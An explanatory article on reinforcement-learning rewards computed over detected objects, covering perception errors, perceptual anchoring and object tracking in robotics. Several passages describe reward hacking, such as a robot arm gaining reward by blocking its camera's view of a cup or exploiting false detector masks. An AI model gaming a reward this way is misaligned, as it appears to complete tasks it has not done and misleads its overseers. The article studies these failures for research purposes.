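# Rewards That Depend on Fallible Object Perception

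## What is a reward written over detected objects?

Reinforcement learning trains a robot or software agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the result, and gradually changes its behaviour to earn higher scores. In many practical tasks the score depends on facts about objects, such as whether the red cups are in the bin, the shoes are on the rack, or the toy is in the gripper. To compute the score, a program must first find the objects, usually in camera images. Such programs make mistakes that can change the score, such as missing an object, mistaking one object for another, or reporting one that is not there.

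A *state* is the full situation of the world at one moment, and an *action* is what the agent does next. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose actions, and training adjusts it. The *reward* is the number that arrives after each action. In the usual formal version, given by Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) in *Reward Machines*, the agent in state s draws an action a from its policy, the world moves to a new state s′, and the reward function returns r(s, a, s′). Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted so that they count for less. *Reward Machines* also notes that an artificial agent has no built-in sense of reward, so someone has to program the reward, even for a robot in the real world.

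### Three cups and a bin

Take a table with two red cups and one blue cup on it, and a bin beside it. The robot should put the red cups in the bin and leave the blue cup alone. A designer could write the reward at each moment as:

reward = (red cups in the bin) − (red cups on the table) − 5 if the blue cup has moved

At the start, both red cups are on the table, so the reward is −2. When the robot lifts one of them, that cup is neither on the table nor in the bin, and the reward rises to −1. Dropping it into the bin raises the reward to 0, and with both red cups in the bin the reward is +2. If the robot puts both red cups in the bin but also moves the blue cup, the reward ends at −3. The blue cup counts as moved if it is more than, say, three centimetres from its starting position, so the state has to include that position.

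### From a camera frame to a number

The robot has to infer how many red cups are in the bin from camera data. Software called the perception module turns that data into a list of objects with classes, positions and identities, and the reward is computed from this list. The module usually works in stages.

First, a detector draws a box around each object it recognises and attaches a class and a confidence score. The robot system in *Show, Don't Tell* (2026) uses either GroundingDINO, a detector that accepts object names as text, or a detector built for the project. SAM2, a segmentation model, then marks which pixels belong to each object. The system adds new data to its representation of the scene only if the data passes a confidence check.

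Next the module compares the new detections with its existing tracks, each of which is a sequence of detections over time that the system treats as one object. If the module detects a red cup two millimetres from where cup-22 stood a frame ago, it extends the track of cup-22. A detection far from every known track starts a new one. *Show, Don't Tell* simplifies the matching by assuming that the scene holds only one object per label, but even then the system cannot guarantee a single entry for each object. The cup scene violates this assumption because two objects fit the label "red cup". Keeping the symbol cup-22 tied to the same physical cup requires another data structure, which roboticists call an anchor.

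The result is an object table. In *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026), each entry holds an identifier, a centre point in three dimensions, a bounding box, and an embedding, a list of numbers that lets software match the object's appearance to a phrase. For the opening frame of the cup scene, a simplified table might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Identity | Class | Position on table (cm) | Confidence |
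|---|---|---|---|
| cup-21 | red cup | 20, 35 | 0.94 |
| cup-22 | red cup | 48, 30 | 0.91 |
| cup-23 | blue cup | 66, 52 | 0.96 |

The software works out predicates from the table. A predicate is a property or relation that is true or false of objects, such as red(x) or in(x, bin). *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses "predicate classifier" for the function that decides whether a predicate holds, and "symbolic state" for the set of all predicates that hold. These classifiers can be very simple. In *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception*, on(a, b) is true when the centre of a lies above the supporting surface of b, within a threshold.

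In the last stage, the program counts no red cups in the bin and two on the table, records no movement of the blue cup, and returns a reward of −2. It no longer uses the confidence scores at this stage, so a cup detected at 0.51 counts as much as one detected at 0.99, provided both passed the cutoff.

### The intended reward and the implemented reward

The labelling function L maps a situation to the set of predicates or events that really hold in it. Its perceived counterpart, L̂, maps the observation o, meaning whatever the sensors have delivered so far, to the set that the perception module reports. With f for the designer's formula, there are two rewards:

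- intended reward: R*(s) = f(L(s))
- implemented reward: R(o) = f(L̂(o))

The designer means R*. The training algorithm receives R.

Suppose the robot's arm swings between the camera and cup-22, and the module deletes the track. The table now lists one red cup, so R = −1. Both red cups are still where they were, so R* = −2. The robot has gained a point by blocking its own view. Even a perfect f gives the wrong reward whenever L̂ differs from L in something that f counts. A mismatch between a symbol in the reward and the physical object or property it should refer to is called a grounding error. A badly designed formula, such as one that omits the blue cup, is a separate problem with separate remedies.

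A single predicate can be wrong in two ways. It can be marked true when the fact does not hold, which is a false positive, or false when the fact does hold, which is a false negative. The reward can also have false positives, where the agent is rewarded for something that has not happened, and false negatives, where it is not rewarded for something that has. An error in a predicate can cause the opposite type of error in the reward, because f can contain a minus sign. For example, the detector's failure to detect the hidden cup was a false negative, but it made the reward too high.

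*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) describes such errors with two numbers per sensor. Sensitivity is the probability that the sensor reports an event when it is present, and specificity is the probability that it reports nothing when the event is absent. Even when both are high, a report can leave a lot of doubt about whether the event is present. In the paper's example, an agent walks a grid of 108 cells, two of which hold coffee machines, and its coffee sensor has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.99. If the agent is equally likely to be in any cell, the probability that a coffee machine is present when the sensor reports one is only about 0.65, because any of the other 106 cells can produce a false alarm.

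*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also distinguishes L from L̂. It calls the fallible estimator an "abstraction model" and allows it to be a neural network, a sensor or a rule of thumb. In its running example, a mining robot must deliver gold but cannot reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. The robot gives one pyrite cell a 0.6 probability of being gold, so with a cutoff at one half, L̂ reports gold where L reports none. Li and colleagues assume that the robot receives true rewards during training, so a perception error corrupts its record of its progress but not the reward. In the cup scene, however, the detector supplies the reward, and no correct signal comes from anywhere else.

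### Formulas over a perfect object list

Much of the work on object-based rewards used simulators and games, where the program already knows every object's position and colour, so L̂ equals L. These systems are examples of what f can look like.

Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2017), in *The Intentional Unintentional Agent*, built a simulated playroom in which an agent pushes coloured blocks around with a "fist". They wanted many tasks without writing each reward by hand, so they composed rewards from properties and relations, each of which returns 1 or 0. The reward for bringing a red object near a blue one is:

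r(s) = Σ red(o₁) · blue(o₂) · near(o₁, o₂, s), summed over all pairs of objects o₁, o₂

A pair adds 1 only if its first member is red, its second is blue, and their centres lie within a set distance. Multiplying relations produces an "and": the task of gathering three blocks on a pad pays 1 only when red, blue and green are all near it. Six relations over the three possible pairs of red block, blue block and fist yield 18 rewards, and one extra block raises the count to 36. The cup reward has the same ingredients:

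R*(s) = Σ red(o) · in(o, bin) − Σ red(o) · on(o, table) − 5 · moved(blue cup)

The formula itself can also be learned. In *Deep Sets for Generalization in RL* (Karch, Colas and colleagues, 2020), a neural network checks each object separately against a goal such as "grasp red cat". A learned logical "or" then combines the results, so the goal counts as reached if any object satisfies it. For goals about relations, the network checks pairs of objects instead (six pairs for four objects). Engineers still had to supply each object's features.

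A language model can also write f. In *OCALM* (Kaufmann, Blüml and colleagues, 2024), the model receives a description of an Atari game and a list of object types with their class, position, size and colour. It first writes small relational functions, such as one that detects a collision, and then a Python reward function that uses them. For *Freeway*, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the generated code adds 1 for reaching the top and a little for progress, and subtracts 1 for hitting a car. Agents trained on such code performed nearly as well as agents trained on the real game score in *Freeway* and *Seaquest*, but worse in *Pong*.

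*Freeway* shows more than one chicken, and the code takes the leftmost as the player's. Kaufmann and colleagues used a framework that supplies the true object list, but they note that a learned detector could be used instead. If a detector reported a phantom chicken near the left edge, the code would take it for the player's and compute the reward from its position. They also report that when they left out the prompts about relations, the code for *Freeway* failed to identify the player's chicken and the agent did not learn. The error that time was in f, since the object list was correct. A person could find that bug by reading the Python, but couldn't find a phantom chicken that way, because the code is the same whether or not the list is right.

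Some rewards depend on the order of events, and the usual device for them is the reward machine, a finite-state machine that pays reward as labelled events occur in a specified order. In the definition of Toro Icarte and colleagues it has a finite set of states U, an initial state u₀, a set of terminal states F, a function that picks the next state from the current one and the events now true, and a function that sets the reward. Their example is an office on a grid, where an agent must fetch coffee and bring it to an office without stepping on the decorations:

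1. The machine starts in u₀, where nothing pays.
2. When the labelling function reports coffee, the machine moves to u₁.
3. When it reports the office while the machine is in u₁, the agent receives 1 and the episode ends.
4. If it reports a decoration at any point, the episode ends with no reward.

The agent receives a reward of 1 for arriving at the office with coffee and 0 for arriving without it, so the reward depends on both the agent's position and the machine's state. The machine receives information about the world only through the labelling function. Parac and colleagues note that most methods for learning such machines from experience assume that the labelling function makes no errors.

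### Rewards computed from real images

On a physical robot, L̂ has to come from sensors. In *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Shahriar, Wang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a robot arm according to the size of a mask. A detector marks the target in the image from a camera near the gripper, and the reward is 2/(1 + e^(−10m)) − 1, where m is the share of pixels marked. The reward is about 0.05 when the mask fills a hundredth of the image and 0.46 when it fills a tenth, so it grows as the arm approaches the target. A large mask over the wrong object raises the reward just as much. With the detector Detic, a Franka arm learned from scratch in 60,000 steps to reach its targets. With Grounding DINO, which produced many false detections in the same setup, the arm failed to reach its targets and the agent tried to exploit the false masks.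 This is a case of reward hacking, in which an agent gets high implemented reward without doing the intended task. The comparison seems to rest on one training run per detector.

In *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a robot with a wrist camera to search shelves for a toy. Their reward at each step is 0.5 · (closeness of the detected box to a target region) + 0.3 · (size of the object's mask) + 10 · (1 if the mask overlaps the target region by more than 10%). Closeness and size never exceed 1, so together they contribute at most 0.8, and nearly all the reward depends on a yes-or-no result from a detector.

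They also estimated how often that fact was wrong. The toy is always out of view at the start, so they flagged any episode whose reward passed 5 within the first 30% of its steps. With the toy on a bookshelf, they flagged 2.7% of episodes when it was a pineapple and 68.8% when it was a duck. The test is crude because it also flags episodes in which the robot finds the toy quickly, but f was identical in both tasks and the gap is large. The duck policy still scored 81.3% on their search metric, against 92.4% for the pineapple policy. It learned from recorded human demonstrations, which gave it less opportunity to find the detector's errors than live trial and error would have.

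Other systems use points on objects. In *A Real-to-Sim-to-Real Approach to Robotic Manipulation*, Patel, Yin and colleagues (2025) give a vision-language model (one that takes both images and text) a photograph with numbered keypoints on a shoe box, a pair of shoes and a rack. The model writes Python code that specifies where the keypoints should end up. The robot then practises in a simulated copy of the scene, where keypoint positions are exact. Perception errors enter instead through the pose estimator, which sets the objects' positions in the copy and later tracks them on the real table, and through the vision-language model, which must work out which numbers belong to which object. On the shoe-placing task, the policies succeeded 78% of the time in simulation and 70% on the real arm.

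Predicates can also vary continuously instead of being only true or false. *Inverse Manipulation through Symbolic Planning and Residual Operator Learning* (2026) computes reward from these "soft" predicates. The reward encourages the robot to restore certain predicates and penalises it for disturbing others that already hold, which the paper calls fences. The blue cup's five-point penalty is a fence in this sense. A soft predicate changes gradually as a cup crosses a threshold, but its value still depends on the position the perception module reports.

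### When the object list is only implicit

A visual reward model is a learned model that scores a robot's behaviour directly from images and an instruction. *RoboReward* (2026) presents general-purpose models of this kind for robotics, built on vision-language models, and *Rewarding DINO* (2026) predicts step-by-step rewards with vision foundation models, which are large networks with broad prior training on images. Such a model may well encode cups, colours and positions in its internal activity, but it has no object table and no boundary between L̂ and f. If the arm hides cup-22 and an explicit pipeline gives one point too many, an engineer can open the table for that frame and find that a row is missing. If a visual reward model makes the same mistake, the engineer has only the image and the score to examine.

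A reward can fit this definition only in part. *GORDON* (Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues, 2026) keeps an explicit list of objects but learns the reward formula. The system turns each video frame into a graph whose nodes are objects, each with a class and a bounding box, and whose edges carry the distances between them. A neural network compresses the graph into a vector. The reward is the negative distance from that vector to the average vector at the end of the demonstrations, plus a bonus when a classifier judges the goal reached. Protopapa and colleagues argue that rewards from raw pixels react too easily to backgrounds and to the robot's own motion. In simulated long tasks, their method succeeded 74.4% of the time, about 35 percentage points above the best competing method that did not rely on a hand-made reward. The method also splits long tasks into stages, so the object list may not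 account for the whole margin. The reward still depends on correct labels. To keep the arm's motion out of the reward, the system deletes every node that the detector labels "robot", so a mislabelled gripper would stay in the graph and be scored as another object.

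## How do robots keep a symbol tied to the same physical object?

The cup reward subtracts five points if the blue cup has moved, so the program has to compare cup-23's current position with its starting position. The comparison is valid only if both positions belong to the same cup, and a camera doesn't guarantee that. Each frame produces a new set of coloured regions, and nothing in a region identifies which object from earlier frames it shows.

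Roboticists came to this problem through planning. A planner may issue the instruction "go near b1", where b1 stands for a particular gas bottle, and the steering software then needs the part of the image that shows that bottle. In *Anchoring Symbols to Sensor Data*, Coradeschi and Saffiotti (2000) observed that every robot with a symbolic component must solve this problem, yet nobody had studied it separately. They used the term anchoring for creating a link between a symbol and the percepts of one physical object and keeping that link correct over time. A percept is a set of measurements assumed to come from one physical object, such as the colour, size and position of a region in an image. They tried the definition on an unmanned aircraft for traffic surveillance and a robot that navigated offices.

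### What an anchor contains

Coradeschi and Loutfi (2008), in *A Review of Past and Future Trends in Perceptual Anchoring*, describe a symbol system, a perceptual system and a relation that connects them. The symbol system has a set X of individual symbols, such as cup-22, and a set P of predicate symbols, such as red. The perceptual system has a set Π of percepts and a set Φ of measurable attributes, such as hue or height, each with a domain D of possible values. The connection is the predicate grounding relation:

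g ⊆ P × Φ × D

The relation g is a list of triples that specifies which measured values match each predicate. If (red, hue, 4°) is in g, a percept with a hue of 4° counts as red. Some predicates, such as "large", fit this scheme badly because they cover a range of values with no sharp edge.

The anchor α(t) changes over time. At each moment t, it holds a symbol, a percept from observing the object, and a signature, which is the best current estimate of the object's observable properties. For cup-22, the signature might be a hue of 4°, a height of 9 cm and a position of (48, 30) on the table. When the cup is out of view and no new percept arrives, the robot can still use the signature.

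Anchoring is a narrow part of the much older symbol grounding problem, which concerns how symbols get their meaning, including symbols for general properties ("blue") and abstract concepts ("difficult"). Anchoring deals only with symbols for individual physical objects, and it also requires the link to survive while the object moves, changes and disappears from view. The two can fail separately. A robot with a flawless g would never call the blue cup red, but it could still mix up cup-21 and cup-22, since both are red.

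### Four routines

Find starts from a symbol, such as b1, and a description, such as "a tall green gas bottle". It checks the existing anchors and current percepts for a match, then returns an anchor whose position the steering software can use. In every perceptual cycle, Track replaces the anchor's percept with the newest one from the same object and updates the signature. If the bottle disappears behind something and reappears, Reacquire selects the new percept that continues the old anchor.

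The Acquire routine starts from the sensors. When a percept fits no existing anchor, the system creates a new anchor and gives it an arbitrary name. *Maintaining Coherent Perceptual Information Using Anchoring* (Loutfi, Coradeschi and Saffiotti, 2005) added this routine, which the 2000 definition lacked, so that a robot could build up a list of objects that no planner had referred to.

All four routines depend on matching, and a match can be incomplete. *Perceptual Anchoring of Symbols for Action* (Coradeschi and Saffiotti, 2001) introduced partial matching to deal with this. For the description "a gas bottle with a yellow mark", the match is complete if the robot sees a gas bottle with a yellow mark. If it sees a gas bottle but no mark, the match is partial, because the mark may be on the far side.

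The same paper considers indefinite descriptions, such as "a red cup", which accept any object that fits. A definite description, such as "the cup in my office", picks out a single object. Reacquire always uses a definite description, because it must find the same object as before, even if three others look just like it.

### Garbage cans in a corridor

Coradeschi and Loutfi illustrate the routines with a robot that patrols corridors, looks for garbage cans with a camera and smells them with an electronic nose. On its first pass the camera detects two cans, and Acquire creates the anchors Gar-1 and Gar-2. The robot drives up to each can, classifies its odour and stores the result in that can's anchor.

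Later someone puts a third can in the corridor. By now the vision software has given its percepts new numbers, and the can that began as Gar-1 is now percept Gar-27. Track links that percept to the old anchor, so the can keeps its name and its stored smell although the robot has not smelled it again. The new can is percept Gar-24, which matches no existing anchor, so the can is named Gar-3.

Then someone takes the third can away. Each anchor has a "life" value, which the system lowers whenever the robot should be perceiving the object but is not. Once Gar-3's life value runs down, the system deletes the anchor, and Find cannot retrieve anything about that can unless the camera detects it again.

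Coradeschi and Loutfi call this a simple solution to a difficult problem, since it is not clear even in principle when to remove an anchor. The object may have left the scene, the stored information may be too old to trust, or the anchor may have come from a sensor glitch. If anchors decay quickly, the robot drops a cup from its object table while the cup is still standing behind its arm, but if they decay slowly, the table keeps listing a cup that someone has carried off.

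### When the robot cannot tell which object is meant

Broxvall, Coradeschi and colleagues (2004), in *Have another look*, sorted the possible outcomes of matching into five cases. The right response depends on the kind of description as well as on the number of candidates:

| What the robot perceives | "A red cup" (indefinite) | "The red cup from before" (definite) |
|---|---|---|
| No match | Search elsewhere | Search elsewhere |
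| Partial matches only | Look again from other positions | Look again from other positions |
| One complete match | Use it | Use it |
| One complete match and some partial ones | Use the complete match | Use the complete match, or look again to rule out the others |
| Several complete matches | Use any of them | Looking again cannot help |

The last cell follows from the definition of a complete match. The robot has already observed every property in the description, and several objects have all of them, so another look can only measure the same properties again. The robot needs a more precise description, but Broxvall and colleagues do not say where it would come from. A later system, described by Coradeschi and Loutfi, got one from its user. When asked for a green garbage can, the system found two and listed them by their position relative to a red ball. The user chose one of the cans,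 and the system added "left of the ball" and "behind the ball" to the description.

When another look could help, Broxvall and colleagues had the robot plan one. The robot pauses its main task and lists hypotheses about which object is the right one, each with a degree of possibility. Suppose b1 is a green gas bottle with a mark, and the robot sees two green bottles with no mark visible on either. It assigns a possibility of 1.0 to "the first has the mark and the second does not", 1.0 to the reverse, and 0.5 to "neither has it". A planner then searches for a sequence of movements and observations that will distinguish between the hypotheses. In the resulting plan, the robot goes to the next position and looks for the mark. If it sees the mark, it anchors b1 to that bottle; if not, it moves on to the following position. The robot can anchor b1 only when a single candidate remains, and it then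 resumes its main task.

Tests of this approach used a wheeled robot with a colour camera in a room with gas bottles. The robot found a bottle that an obstacle hid from the starting position, and it drove around a red bottle until it saw the mark on the far side. In another test, the robot anchored one of two identical bottles, left the room and came back. Only position could distinguish the bottles, and the robot's estimate of its own position had drifted too far to be useful. The planner had the robot re-estimate its location, after which it could use the bottle's old coordinates to identify the right one. These are demonstrations on one robot, without success rates over repeated trials. Broxvall, Coradeschi and colleagues (2005), in *Recovery Planning for Ambiguous Cases in Perceptual Anchoring*, repeated the approach on a robot that also had an electronic nose, so it could compare smells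 when two objects looked alike.

Broxvall and colleagues admit that the diagnosis can be wrong. The description may be false, the object may have changed shape, or a percept may be misleading, as when the camera software classifies a reflection as a coloured mark. The robot may then mistake a match for a mismatch, or the reverse, and assign the situation to the wrong case. This is worse than ordinary uncertainty because the robot may not check again. If a reflection makes an unmarked bottle look marked, the robot finds one complete match, which is the ideal case, and never plans the second look that would have exposed the error.

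### Keeping several hypotheses open

A program that must assign every percept to an object immediately will sometimes assign one wrongly and then base later assignments on the mistake. *Semantic world modeling using probabilistic multiple hypothesis anchoring* (Elfring, van den Dries and colleagues, 2013) describes a world model for household robots that postpones the decision. It uses multiple hypothesis tracking, which keeps a tree of possible assignments. Suppose the two red cups slide past each other behind the robot's arm. The tree then has one branch in which each cup is back on its own side and another in which they have swapped. Later frames raise or lower the probability of each branch.

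The tree grows exponentially, so the software has to cut branches. Yi, Günther and Hertzberg (2024) explain in *The Dynamic Anchoring Agent* that the usual pruning commits to an assignment after a fixed number of frames, cannot restore a deleted branch, and does not guarantee that the delay was long enough. Two identical cups are hard to track because both branches fit every later frame equally well. If the tracker keeps the wrong branch, it makes an identity switch, an error in which one object's identity passes to another.

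### Reasoning about objects out of sight

Persson, Zuidberg Dos Martires and colleagues (2019) argued in *Semantic Relational Object Tracking* that a full tree of hypotheses becomes unmanageable as the number of objects grows. They used a learned matching function for objects the camera can see and a separate reasoning program for those it cannot.

The matching function compares each new detection with each stored anchor on five scores between 0 and 1:

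- Class: 0 if the two labels differ, and otherwise a number that falls as the classifier's two confidence values move apart.
- Colour: the correlation between the two colour histograms, rescaled.
- Position: e^(−d), where d is the distance between the detection and the anchor's last position.
- Size: the sum of the smaller box dimensions divided by the sum of the larger ones.
- Time: 2/(1 + e^k), where k is the time since the system last observed the anchored object.

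In the cup scene, cup-21 and cup-22 stand 28 cm apart. With distance measured in metres, a detection of cup-21 gets a position score of about 0.75 against the anchor of cup-22, and identical cups also score close to 1 on colour and size. The scores alone do little to distinguish the two cups, so the system has to compare all the candidates in a frame and assign each detection to the anchor that fits best.

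To learn how to combine the scores, Persson and colleagues had people pause the system and mark which stored anchor, if any, a new detection belonged to. This gave 5,400 labelled comparisons. The best classifier, trained on 70% of them, was right on 96.4% of the rest. This accuracy is per comparison, and a long track involves many comparisons. The data were split at random, and one pause could produce several comparisons, so closely related examples may have appeared in both the training and test sets and inflated the measured accuracy.

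The reasoning program takes over when an object vanishes. It is written in a probabilistic logic language and represents the hidden object's position as a set of sampled guesses. If the object disappeared close to something that could be covering it, the program moves the guesses with the cover. In one demonstration, a hand covered an apple, carried it across the table and let go. The matching function on its own lost apple-1 and registered the fruit as a new object, apple-3. When the reasoning program supplied an estimated position, the system recovered apple-1. The system also tracked a small block through a shell game with three identical larger blocks. Earlier work on boxes packed inside boxes avoided the identity problem by putting a printed marker on each box, whereas this system used only colour and depth images.

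One weakness was that the anchor stored only the average of the guesses. If a ball could be under either of two mugs, the average lies between them, where there is no mug. Zuidberg Dos Martires, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Symbolic Learning and Reasoning with Noisy Data for Probabilistic Anchoring*, let the anchor hold several possible positions at once. To test this, they covered the camera with a hand, hid a ball under one of three larger objects, uncovered the camera and shuffled the objects. The system couldn't detect which object hid the ball, so it spread its guesses over the objects and moved the guesses with them. When the ball reappeared, the system gave it the same name as before.

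They also replaced a hand-written rule for guessing which object covers a vanished one with a learned rule. The old rule treated every higher object within a distance of 0.3 of the vanished one as equally likely to be the cover. The learned rule gives an object at distance d the probability 1/(1 + e^(16.9d − 0.8)) of being the cover, which is 0.69 at distance 0, 0.29 at 0.1 and 0.01 at 0.3. The evidence for all this is a handful of filmed scenarios, with no error rates.

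To match a new detection to an object, the system compares it with every guessed position and keeps only the best score. A second, identical ball that rolled out from beside any of the three objects would so match ball-1 about as well as the original ball would. Zuidberg Dos Martires and colleagues acknowledge that a fully probabilistic matching function has yet to be built.

### Identical objects and what they contain

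Yi and colleagues designed their Dynamic Anchoring Agent to handle objects that look alike. Its multiple hypothesis tracker produces short, reliable tracks. When a track ends, the agent marks its anchor as lost. When a new track begins, the agent compares it with the lost anchors by appearance, position and expected spatial relations. For example, if box A held the power drill before the camera lost sight of both boxes, the box that now holds the drill is probably box A.

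They tested the idea on simulated data with two containers and two cups, one of which was always inside a container. The objects moved in and out of view, and the detector missed 40% of them and sometimes reported objects that were not there. Performance was measured with IDF1, which combines the share of reported identities that are correct with the share of true identities that the system recovers. On the shortest runs, of 500 steps, the tracker alone scored 60.7 and the full agent scored 84.2. On the longest, of 2,000 steps, the tracker scored 24.1 and the agent 72.0. Across all runs, the scores were 37.7 and 74.4. The paper reports an advantage of almost 50%, which fits the gap in percentage points on the longest runs but not the overall gap of about 37 points.

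In three runs with a real camera, the agent correctly named two identical boxes, one holding a drill and the other coloured boards. In one of these runs, someone swapped the boxes while the camera was covered. The agent can't tell the boxes apart if both contain a drill, as Yi and colleagues say. The method also assumes that the contents stay in the same box. If someone moved the drill to the other box while the camera was covered, the agent would identify the wrong box as box A.

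### Using the robot's own actions

A robot usually has a record of what it has just done, and it can use that record to work out where a hidden object went. *Maintaining a Reliable World Model using Action-aware Perceptual Anchoring* (Liang, Choi and Kwok, 2021) describes a system that does this. When an action such as "insert the plug into the case" succeeds, the system records that the plug is attached to the case. From then on, the plug's anchor moves with the case, whether or not the camera can see the plug. Attachments can be nested, so if a hand picks up the case, the plug's anchor follows the hand.

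For everything else, the system assumes that objects move only when an agent moves them, that they do not jump between frames, and that real objects are detected consistently. It uses the last assumption to give each object a confidence value. In the robot experiment, each cycle with a matching detection adds 0.05 to an object's confidence and each miss subtracts 0.1. The system reasons about where an object might be hidden only if its confidence has reached 0.5, which a phantom detection that flickers for a few frames never does.

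The main test used 1,371 rendered videos in which cones slide over a small golden ball and sometimes carry it away. The score is the overlap between the predicted and the true box around the ball, as a percentage of the area the two boxes cover together. The strongest competitor was OPNet, a neural network trained on labelled positions of hidden objects:

| State of the ball | OPNet | Action-aware anchoring |
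|---|---|---|
| Visible | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Behind another object | 80.2 | 82.2 |
| Under a cone | 77.1 | 80.8 |
| Carried by a cone | 56.0 | 68.3 |
| All frames | 82.4 | 84.7 |

The gain is largest when the ball moves while hidden, which is where knowing about the action should help most. But the comparison favours the action-aware system, which received the dataset's labels for when a cone had covered something, while OPNet had to work that out from the video. These labels are a fair substitute for a robot's log of its own commands, although a logged grasp may have missed. The system would need a recogniser to identify other people's actions, which Liang and colleagues leave to future work.

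They also replaced the object detector's boxes with the true ones, and the overall score rose from 84.7 to 96.3. Most of the remaining error therefore came from detection rather than the rules. The rules also failed, mainly when the ball moved while it was behind something, which the system assumes cannot happen. A tight threshold on how far an object may move between frames made the system treat a fast object as two objects, while a loose one let it tie real anchors to false detections.

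Finally, the system ran on a robot arm that assembled a gearbox with a person. The camera sat on the arm, so picking up one part hid most of the others. The detector, fine-tuned to recognise gearbox parts, numbered them in order of appearance, so when one casing left the picture, the other could get its number. The anchoring layer kept each part's number fixed, and the robot finished the assembly.

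### Object permanence without labels

By 2026, neural networks could learn some of this from raw video. Psychologists use "object permanence" to mean understanding that things still exist when out of sight, and computer vision has borrowed the term for models that keep track of an object's identity and position while it is hidden. Most such models learned from labelled boxes and identities, but in *iSEE*, Paudel, Chhatkuli and colleagues (2026) trained one without labels.

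They build on a kind of network that describes a video with a fixed number of "slots", each a list of numbers that comes to represent one object or region. Earlier networks of this type rewrote every slot in every frame, so when a cone covered a ball, the ball's slot came to represent whatever was now visible at that spot, and the network lost track of the ball.

iSEE splits each slot into 60 numbers for appearance and 4 for position. It also measures how strongly the current frame supports each slot, compared with the strongest support that slot has had so far. If the support falls below one threshold, the network freezes the appearance. Only when it rises above a second, higher threshold does the network start updating again, so that a brief partial glimpse does not end the freeze. Meanwhile a component called the walker keeps moving the position by following the visible material at the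 place where the object vanished. The walker learns only from where objects reappear.

On rendered videos with a fixed camera, iSEE returned 86% of reappearing objects to their own slots, against 32% for the network it builds on. For objects hidden longer than about four seconds, the share was 77.5%, or 64.2% with a moving camera. iSEE did much worse on real driving video, where it returned 48.4% of cars to their own slots, against 29.0% for the older network and 87.1% for a tracker trained with labels. Paudel and colleagues report that a hidden object's slot can switch to a similar-looking object, so the problem with the two red cups remains. Slots also have no names, so other software would have to establish that slot 7 is cup-22 before a reward could refer to it.

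### Persistent scene graphs

A scene graph names objects by storing them as nodes, with relations such as "on" or "inside" as edges. A persistent scene graph keeps the same nodes as the robot moves and gathers more views. *OpenSplatGraph* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) builds its graph from a dense three-dimensional map in which every small cell of space holds a numerical summary of what the camera recorded there. These summaries can be compared with text, so given the query "red cup", the system selects the cells that match, groups neighbouring ones into objects, and gives each object a label, a centre and a bounding box.

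This performs Find. A short rule performs Reacquire by reusing the identifier of the nearest earlier object within a set distance that has the same label and whose identifier is still free. If there is no such object, the rule issues a new identifier. The map is far richer than anything the corridor robot had, but the identity rule uses less information than the five scores of Persson and colleagues, since it ignores colour, size and elapsed time except as far as the label reflects them. If someone swaps the two red cups between queries, each takes over the other's identifier. If someone moves a cup beyond the distance limit, it becomes a new object with no history, which is a problem for any reward that depends on whether the cup has moved.

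The graph's edges are predicates like those used in rewards. The system marks one object as inside another when the second object's bounding box contains the first's, so in(cup-22, bin) depends on both boxes and the cup's identifier being correct.

### Who is moving the cups?

In all of these experiments, the robot's actions either help the anchoring or do not affect it. The explicit goal of Broxvall and colleagues' recovery planner is to find the correct anchor, and every movement it plans serves to rule out a wrong candidate. In the shell game, a person shuffles the blocks and the system only watches.

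In reinforcement learning on anchored objects, the policy moves the cups, the arm that blocks the view and often the camera as well. If a wrong anchor yields more reward than the right one, training reinforces the behavior that produces the wrong anchor. The routines for looking again don't prevent this by themselves, because the policy will use them only if a second look increases its reward.

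## Which perception errors corrupt which rewards?

A wrong anchor can raise or lower the reward. The cup reward went up by a point when the arm hid cup-22 on the table, but it goes down by a point if the perception module misses the same cup in the bin. The direction depends on the kind of error and on how the formula uses the missing or mistaken fact.

### Eight kinds of error

*Using Domain Knowledge to Correct Anchoring Errors in a Cognitive Architecture* (Mininger and Laird, 2019) sorts anchoring errors into five types: missing, false, misidentified, merged and fragmented anchors. A list for rewards also has to cover swapped identities, misread colours and objects of a kind the perception module never learned.

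- Missed detection: the object exists, but the object table has no row for it. Usually something covers the object. This is a missing anchor in Mininger and Laird's terms.
- Phantom detection: the table has a row for an object that does not exist, usually because of sensor noise (a false anchor).
- Lost track: the module detects the object but fails to match it to its earlier track, so it starts a new track with a new name (a misidentified anchor). This often happens when an object disappears behind the robot's arm and reappears somewhere else.
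- Identity switch: the error described earlier for the two red cups, typical when similar objects overlap or pass behind something.
- Merge: several objects share one row because the software found no boundary between them (a merged anchor).
- Split: one object takes up several rows, for example when the arm crosses in front of it and leaves two visible pieces (a fragmented anchor).
- Wrong class or attribute: the row has the right position but the wrong label, as when a blue cup looks red under a coloured lamp.
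- Unfamiliar object: the module never learned this kind of object, so it ignores the object or gives it the name of something else.

Mininger and Laird tested how such errors affect a task. A robot arm had to find one of six foam blocks, such as the heaviest, and put it on a goal region. The arm could learn a block's (simulated) weight only by putting the block on a scale, and it stored the result in the block's anchor. When an anchor was lost, the arm had to weigh the block again, and a run counted as a failure after thirty moves.

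The basic agent relied only on the anchoring software. It failed every time, even when each block had its own bin, because the arm covered each block it moved and the tracker lost it. A second agent sent the tracker the location where it had just put each block. This agent handled the easiest layout but struggled when it had to stack blocks. The full agent also kept its own set of anchors, compared them with the tracker's and looked for the cause of each discrepancy. It did well in all four layouts, each averaged over four runs. It could separate merged blocks only if it had previously seen them apart, and it could not detect swapped names at all, because the resulting table is the same as if the two objects had traded places.

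Their simple tracker matched blocks by position and volume. Newer trackers make fewer errors. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) reports results for the tracker SAM2 on videos of robots setting tables and sorting groceries and rubbish. Starting from correct boxes, SAM2 followed 98.3% of objects without losing them. It lost 1.0% for good and confused another 0.6% with a nearby object. But a reward usually depends on several objects. With ten objects and independent errors, the chance that the tracker loses or confuses at least one is about 15%.

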